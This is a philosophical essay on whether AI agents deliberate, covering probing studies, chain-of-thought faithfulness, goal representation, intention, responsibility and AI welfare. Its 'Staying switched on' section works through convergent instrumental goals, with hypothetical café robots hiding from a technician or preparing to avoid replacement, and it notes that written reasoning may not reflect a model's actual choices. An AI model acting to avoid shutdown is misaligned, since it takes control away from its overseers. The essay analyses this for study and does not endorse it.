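Probes, such as those used to read the Sokoban network's arrows, have similar limits. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, so probes can't reveal a thought that nobody expected. They can also detect the wrong property. Millière and Buckner describe probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. Instead of truth, the probes were evidently detecting something that correlates with it in simple sentences.

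Some newer work comes closer to finding the structure of a thought. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activity and another to find countries. A third detects which name the model has bound to which country. Together, the probes can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy." If a model represents Greg, Italy and the link between them separately, its representations have reusable parts.

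Chalmers's sense of "propositional" is broader than the propositional view's. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he counts a mouse's map of its surroundings and even a thermostat's target temperature as generalised propositional attitudes. A perfect thought log could therefore be full of entries that are compatible with the precursor view. To support the propositional view, researchers would also have to show that the logged states have sentence-like parts and that the network's inferences depend on those parts.

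### A map and a plan in a grid

The researchers who tested the model with keys also looked for its beliefs and plans. They used 300 grids without keys, ranging from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like. The model could see the whole grid and attempted each one ten times. It always chose the best available move on open grids, but did so only 66.6 per cent of the time in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was not relying on a few familiar layouts.

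They then recorded the network's activity just before the model began to write its reasoning, and trained a probe to predict what was in each square from that activity. The probe was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. A simpler probe was right only 39 per cent of the time on a grid size where this one was right 76 per cent of the time, so the information is not stored in an easily readable form.

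The map could explain some of the model's errors. If the network has the goal in the wrong place, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on its own map. The researchers checked how often this happened:

| Grid | Best move on the real grid | Best move on the decoded map | Errors that the map would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
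| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the decoded map would justify 57.9 per cent of the errors. But when the goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four possible moves are equally good, so a map with random mistakes would also justify many errors by chance. It would help to know how many. The moves also fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the decoded map, which one wouldn't expect if the model chose its moves using exactly that map.

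A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using the model's activity from before the written reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activity from after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Over longer stretches, the earlier activity gave better predictions, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do this only once in a thousand times, but routes often continue in a straight line, so an intelligent guesser could do better than that without reading any plan. The map's accuracy also fell after the reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent.

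Before the model writes anything, it seems to represent a rough map and a rough route. Afterwards, it seems to represent its next move more clearly and everything else less clearly. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model towards choosing the next action. The route may also have moved into the text. Once the model has written "right twice, then up", it can read the route from those words and no longer needs to keep it in its internal activity.

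The evidence that the model uses this map is weak. The researchers replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect on the move. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, adding arrows to the plan reliably made the player take another path.

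### Written and unwritten reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps them solve hard problems. When a person works through a proof on paper, each line depends on the lines before it. Millière and Buckner warn that a model's written steps may not depend on each other in this way, so the text may not be the deliberation itself. In some experiments, the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct, and some models did better after training on steps that made no sense.

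A language model needs to write out text to solve some problems that take many steps in sequence, because the network does only a fixed amount of computation for each word. Writing gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. But these could help it even if the steps do not mean to the network what they mean to a reader.

A model can also settle on a goal before it writes any of the relevant text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model writing rhyming verse chose possible rhyme words before it began the line that would end in one of them. The rhyme word is the goal and the words leading up to it are the means, although someone reading the poem couldn't tell that the rhyme word was chosen first.

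The rhyming result doesn't settle whether such unwritten work is inference. Millière and Buckner describe a small network that learned to follow chains such as "a is 3, b is a, c is b" and report the value of c. It first relied on shortcuts tied to particular cases, but ended up with a general procedure that works whatever the letters and numbers are, which is very close to following a rule because of its form. Full-sized language models seem to rely less strictly on form. One study found a part of the network that handles syllogisms regardless of their subject, but other parts could override it when the conclusion conflicted with information about the world learned in training. Like people, models also do better on Wason's card problem when it concerns something realistic.

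Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. Some philosophers require a reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion, and Millière and Buckner think the case that language models reason in this sense is tenuous. They find the evidence increasingly suggestive on accounts that require only general, structure-sensitive steps between representations.

### In the text, in the network or in both

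The party planner's network stores nothing from one day to the next, so anything that has to last until Valentine's Day must be in the text. If the planner has promised a neighbour that there will be music, the promise affects Friday's plan only because a sentence in the text records it. Bratman thought that intentions keep people's earlier decisions in force, and the text does much the same for the planner, which therefore does not have to choose a venue again every morning.

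The text can supply the premises and store the conclusion, but it can't deliberate by itself. Suppose the planner has to decide between the café and the park, and the model writes that the park will be cold in February, so the café is better. The network may have weighed the two places as it wrote, with each sentence affecting the next. Or it may have settled on the café before writing anything and then produced a reason, much as Carruthers's tennis player explained a stroke he had already begun. In either case, the step from "the park will be cold" to "the café is better" takes place in the network.

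A language agent sometimes deliberates using both text and network and sometimes using only the network, probably depending on how hard the choice is. When the text contributes, the agent fits the propositional view better than any animal or game-playing program discussed so far, because it works from sentences that it can combine to pursue almost any goal. When the network makes the choice alone, we again have to work out from activity and behaviour, as with the rat at the junction, whether a comparison of predicted results would be enough.

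An experimenter could find out which is happening in a particular choice. Before the planner starts to write, the experimenter would use a probe on the network to try to predict which venue it will choose. The experimenter would then stop the planner halfway through its reasoning, change "the park will be cold" to "the park has a heated hall", and let it continue. If it still chose the café, as the probe had predicted, the written reason probably did not decide the choice. If it switched to the park, the sentence contributed to the choice, though perhaps only because "heated" is an encouraging word. To rule that out, the experimenter could instead write that the park's hall is free for library members, when a memory from days earlier records that the planner joined the library. Neither sentence favours the park much by itself, so a switch would suggest that the planner had combined them.

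## What each answer implies for artificial agents

Suppose a café buys two robots to fetch coffee. The reasoning robot stores sentences about what people have ordered and where things are, and infers from them what to do. The ranking robot stores a world model made of numbers and chooses by forward search. Both do the job equally well. On the propositional view only the reasoning robot deliberates, and on the precursor view both do. The café's owner may not care whether the robots deliberate, but she probably cares what they are trying to do, whether they will let her switch them off, who is to blame if they hurt someone, and whether they can be mistreated.

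### Goals that combine

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) starts from two properties of goals. A goal steers behaviour towards whatever would achieve it, and it combines with other goals and with new information. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon will train for it. If she also wants to avoid injury, she will increase her distance slowly, and if she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will stretch.

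Behaviours are harder to combine than goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with two good routes to a big cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. If the rat averaged the routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route.

The reasoning robot can join two goals with the word "and", but the ranking robot may be able to do something similar. Abel and Ho cite work by Tasse and colleagues in which, under a few assumptions, reward functions follow the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not". A system could then combine goals logically without storing any of them as sentences.

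Abel and Ho also separate a goal's form from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan from because one can start with a single dish. In reinforcement learning, a goal takes the form of rewards. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho locate its meaning in the agent's preferences over policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation.

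Ordinary rewards can't express every preference. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and sets a sign in each to red or green, and its owner only wants the signs to match. Let each reward depend only on the room and the colour, with totals of $u_R$ or $u_G$ for red or green upstairs, and $d_R$ or $d_G$ downstairs. Then

$$(u_R + d_R) + (u_G + d_G) = (u_R + d_G) + (u_G + d_R)$$

The left side adds up the two policies that make the signs match, and the right side adds up the two that don't. If both matching policies were worth more than both of the others, the left side would be larger. So no rewards of this kind can express what the owner wants. Abel and colleagues proved a general result of this sort in 2021.

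The sentence "the signs should match" easily expresses the robot's goal. But so does a reward of 1 whenever the robot picks the same colour as last time, provided it remembers that colour. Memory therefore matters more here than having the goal in sentence form. Similarly, in Abel and Ho's comparison of goal languages, temporal logic, which has terms such as "until" and "eventually", can express more than ordinary rewards, but so can rewards that account for risk, which are not propositional.

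Both robots therefore have goals in the sense needed to predict their behavior. A strict defender of the propositional view might say the ranking robot has a target, not a desire, but this wouldn't change what anyone should expect it to do. The difference matters when the owner wants to change the goal. She can tell the reasoning robot to serve children first unless someone else is in a hurry. Somebody has to turn that instruction into numbers for the ranking robot, and may get them wrong.

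### What a robot intends

Knowing an agent's goal doesn't immediately tell us which effects of its actions it intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Let $\pi$ be what Bob does, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $Y_\pi$ an outcome fixed as $\pi$ would have made it. Bob intends the outcome if

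$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller part of the outcome would be enough. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 30, so the fire is worth 70 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurers were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 70, so Bob intends to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. Lawyers call this direct intent. A broader legal notion, indirect intent, also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the loss of the car.

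The calculation uses the agent's own model of the world. In another example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend the death, because he thought the pedestrian was someone else. Ward and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs with a causal graph, which need not contain sentences, even though the example seems to favour the propositional view. The ranking robot could make the same kind of mistake if its model had separate entries for a customer at the counter and the same customer at her table.

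Ward and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't mention beliefs. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, one program had always found the coin at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. A program that had trained with coins in many places changed course.

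The two versions agree for an agent that always takes the best available action and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems don't always behave this way. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would have to find out what the model represented, whichever view of deliberation is right.

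The behavioural test is also very permissive. A thermostat seems to pass it because it turns off the heating if the room is going to be warm anyway, but it doesn't deliberate even on the precursor view.

### Staying switched on

Ward and colleagues use a coffee robot of their own to show that agents intend their means as well as their ends. To deliver coffee, the robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It intends all of these steps because it could skip any that were certain to happen anyway.

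Staying on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals, because they expect systems with very different final goals to share them. It is natural to describe this as a robot's *wanting* to survive, which makes the danger seem to depend on beliefs and desires. Sourbut, whose minimal definition of deliberation required neither, restates the argument without them. It goes roughly like this:

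1. The system can't reliably achieve its goal in a single round of choosing.
2. Some of its options lead to further rounds of choosing directed at the same goal, whether by the system itself, a copy or a helper.
3. Other things being equal, these options serve the goal better, especially if the later rounds have more information, computing power or resources.
4. The system has such an option among its proposals and ranks it higher as a result.

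Steps 1 to 3 describe the task and the world. They don't require the system to represent anything, and many organisms have evolved to persist and reproduce without beliefs about survival. Step 4 requires options and a ranking, but no inference over propositional attitudes.

Suppose each day's work is worth 1 to the ranking robot, and each later day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. Working indefinitely is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A technician arrives to switch the robot off for good at the end of the day. If it works as usual, it gets 1 in total. If it hides from him today and returns to work tomorrow, it gets 0 today and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from then on, so it hides.

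If only the present day counted, the robot would get 1 for working and 0 for hiding, so it would let the technician switch it off. It would also let this happen if each day's work scored −1 and hiding scored 0, since the totals would then be −1 for working and −9 for hiding. Whether the robot hides therefore depends on how many days the ranking covers and what the robot stands to gain, not on whether it stores sentences.

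Sourbut leaves open whether a particular system will discover options like hiding, and the ability to make inferences could affect this. A robot that relies on stored values would have to learn this option from experience, perhaps from thousands of simulated shutdowns in training. One that searches forward can hide the first time if its world model predicts what the technician will do. The reasoning robot might read in a memo that the café is replacing all its older machines on Friday, remember that it is one of them, infer that it will be replaced, and start preparing before then to avoid it.

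The owner therefore needs an off switch that works on both robots, and she shouldn't feel reassured if an expert tells her that one of them has no beliefs. But the reasoning robot needs wider testing, because it can use information that nobody meant as a warning. She may also be able to read its plan, if its sentences actually determine its choices.

### Who is to blame

In a 2026 talk, Sripada argued that no agent with a reinforcement-learning architecture can be morally responsible in the sense that would make it appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for what it does.

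An agent's reward function, which has to come from a designer or from biology, determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might take the grapes by accident, or because it has mistaken them for cheese. But if its predictions are accurate and it makes no errors, it will take the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because the rewards determine what counts as improvement. If the rewards instead favour something bad, the agent can't knowingly and competently do good, and can't learn to, so Sripada concludes that it isn't responsible for the bad things it does.

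People do come to care about new things. Sripada gives the example of an attachment to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, that grows out of camaraderie with one's father and friends and a liking for athletic displays. He treats these sources as an innate basis, which serves as the fixed reward function.

He also considers several possible solutions. Giving the agent a larger world to act in doesn't change its rewards, and adding randomness only makes it less predictable. The agent could learn its reward function, but it would need a higher-order reward function to learn by, and that one would be fixed.

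A subtler reply compares aims with probabilities. Someone who starts with the wrong probability for a hypothesis will approach the truth with enough evidence, unless she started at 0 or 1, so perhaps enough experience would correct bad aims too. Sripada answers that the person's probabilities correspond to an agent's learned values, which do change, and not to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard that makes one set of probabilities better than another, which evidence doesn't change.

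The propositional view suggests another solution, since an agent that reasons with sentences can reason about norms. Sripada imagines an agent that is rewarded for doing whatever morality requires. It begins by deceiving others for its own benefit, then asks whether it could rationally will this as a universal law, concludes that it could not, and stops. But an agent rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require could follow the same reasoning to the same principle and have no motivation to act on it.

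*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a program that doesn't quite fit this answer. The program has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, and may find people on the bridge or in the water. A separate module infers obligations from such facts, using rules like "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and priorities for when obligations conflict. Other components then make the program comply, even if a rescue delays the delivery. If the program ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about drowning, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, corrects it, and the program adds the rule.

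This program can go against its delivery rewards because of something it has inferred, so reasoning about norms changes what an agent with fixed rewards can do. But a wicked judge could teach it wicked rules, and it would follow them just as faithfully. Perhaps the program isn't responsible for what it does, because its principles come from outside it. That brings back an older argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson, that nobody is responsible for an action unless they are responsible for the principles behind it. Sripada wanted his argument to work without that claim.

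de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives inference a role even without a separate module. On this account, a reward signal is evidence of how valuable something is, much as light on the retina is evidence of how far away something is. Someone who wants a doughnut and reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, although she has received no new reward. Reasoning could therefore correct bad reward signals. But the quantity that the agent is trying to estimate never changes, so Sripada could direct his argument at that quantity instead.

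His argument may also prove too much. A kind person who understands her situation may be unable to choose cruelty, and most people would still praise her kindness. If being unable to choose otherwise doesn't cancel praise, he needs to explain why it would cancel blame.

The two views largely agree about blame for the café accident. If Sripada is right, neither robot is to blame for the customer's fall, and the owner should look to the people who designed and supervised the robot. The views differ more over how to prevent another accident. The owner can explain to the reasoning robot why customers matter more than speed, then check whether it also slows down near a delivery driver, whom she didn't mention. The ranking robot can't use her explanation, so someone has to change its rewards or its predictions.

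### Whether things can go badly for a robot

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if language agents have desires, they can probably have wellbeing too. On a popular theory, how well your life goes depends on how far your desires are satisfied. If the party planner in Smallville wants to hold a party, a successful party is good for it. On other theories, wellbeing consists of goods such as knowledge and achievement, which an artificial agent might also have.

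The obvious objection is that nothing can be good or bad for something that isn't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that anything that can have at least one of the goods that make up wellbeing is capable of wellbeing, a principle they call Simple Connection. If satisfying a desire is one of these goods, and desires don't require consciousness, then wellbeing doesn't either.

To support the principle, they imagine a being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, and then gains one permanent experience, of a plain white visual field. It would be odd if its satisfied desires started to count because of that experience. They add that a person's life can improve while she is unconscious, if something she wants happens as she sleeps. Someone could answer that she is still *capable* of consciousness. But then a being that had this capacity and never used it would also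 qualify, which makes requiring consciousness much less appealing.

Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* rejects these arguments and defends the consciousness requirement. *Desire-fulfilment and consciousness* reaches a conclusion like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, but faults earlier arguments for relying on too simple a version of the desire theory.

A defender of the desire theory may still hold that only some desires matter for wellbeing. Chris Heathwood distinguishes a mere disposition to pursue something from genuine attraction to it, and holds that only attraction matters. A man with a strange compulsion to turn on every radio he sees, for example, gains nothing when he succeeds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that genuine attraction might be a disposition that comes from reasoning about how to achieve one's basic goals, which would exclude habits. It would also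 exclude the ranking robot unless forward search counts as reasoning, so on this account, who can have wellbeing depends partly on what counts as deliberation.

A ranking also doesn't distinguish what is good for an agent from what is harmful, a distinction that a theory of wellbeing seems to need. Abel and Ho note that adding the same number to the utility of every outcome doesn't change an agent's preferences. Suppose the ranking robot assigns 9 to a life in a busy café and 4 to a life in an empty one. If we subtract 10 from each, they become −1 and −6, but the robot chooses as before. Its preferences therefore don't determine whether the empty café is a modest good for it or a harm. The reasoning robot's desire for a busy café gives a clearer answer, because the café is either busy or it isn't.

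One could look for a dividing line in the ranking robot by asking when it would rather be off. Subtracting a fixed amount from *each day's* reward can change that choice, because the total subtracted grows with every day the robot stays on. But the choice is at best a rough guide, since people often want to go on living through periods that are bad for them.

Agency might also matter in its own right. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats agency as a possible ground of moral status and holds that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic, or both. It considers intentional agency (pursuing goals through states like beliefs and desires), reflective agency (also endorsing or rejecting those states), and rational agency (also assessing whether they are justified). The ranking robot has at most intentional agency. Rejecting a desire seems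 to require thinking about it, which the reasoning robot could do if some of its sentences were about itself. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it.

Accepting the precursor view doesn't commit anyone to moral concern for every system that ranks options. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) denies that minimal agency necessarily confers moral status. However, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that current reinforcement-learning programs matter morally because their learning resembles reward learning in animal brains and they may have limited consciousness, though they probably matter less than insects.

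If consciousness is necessary for wellbeing, the owner can't tell which robot she can harm just by finding out which one reasons. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. A ranking might represent things this way without sentences, but the robot would still have to be conscious. If satisfied desires are enough for wellbeing without consciousness, the propositional view gives the owner a reason to hesitate before she deletes the reasoning robot's goals. On the precursor view, perhaps she should also hesitate before resetting the other robot.
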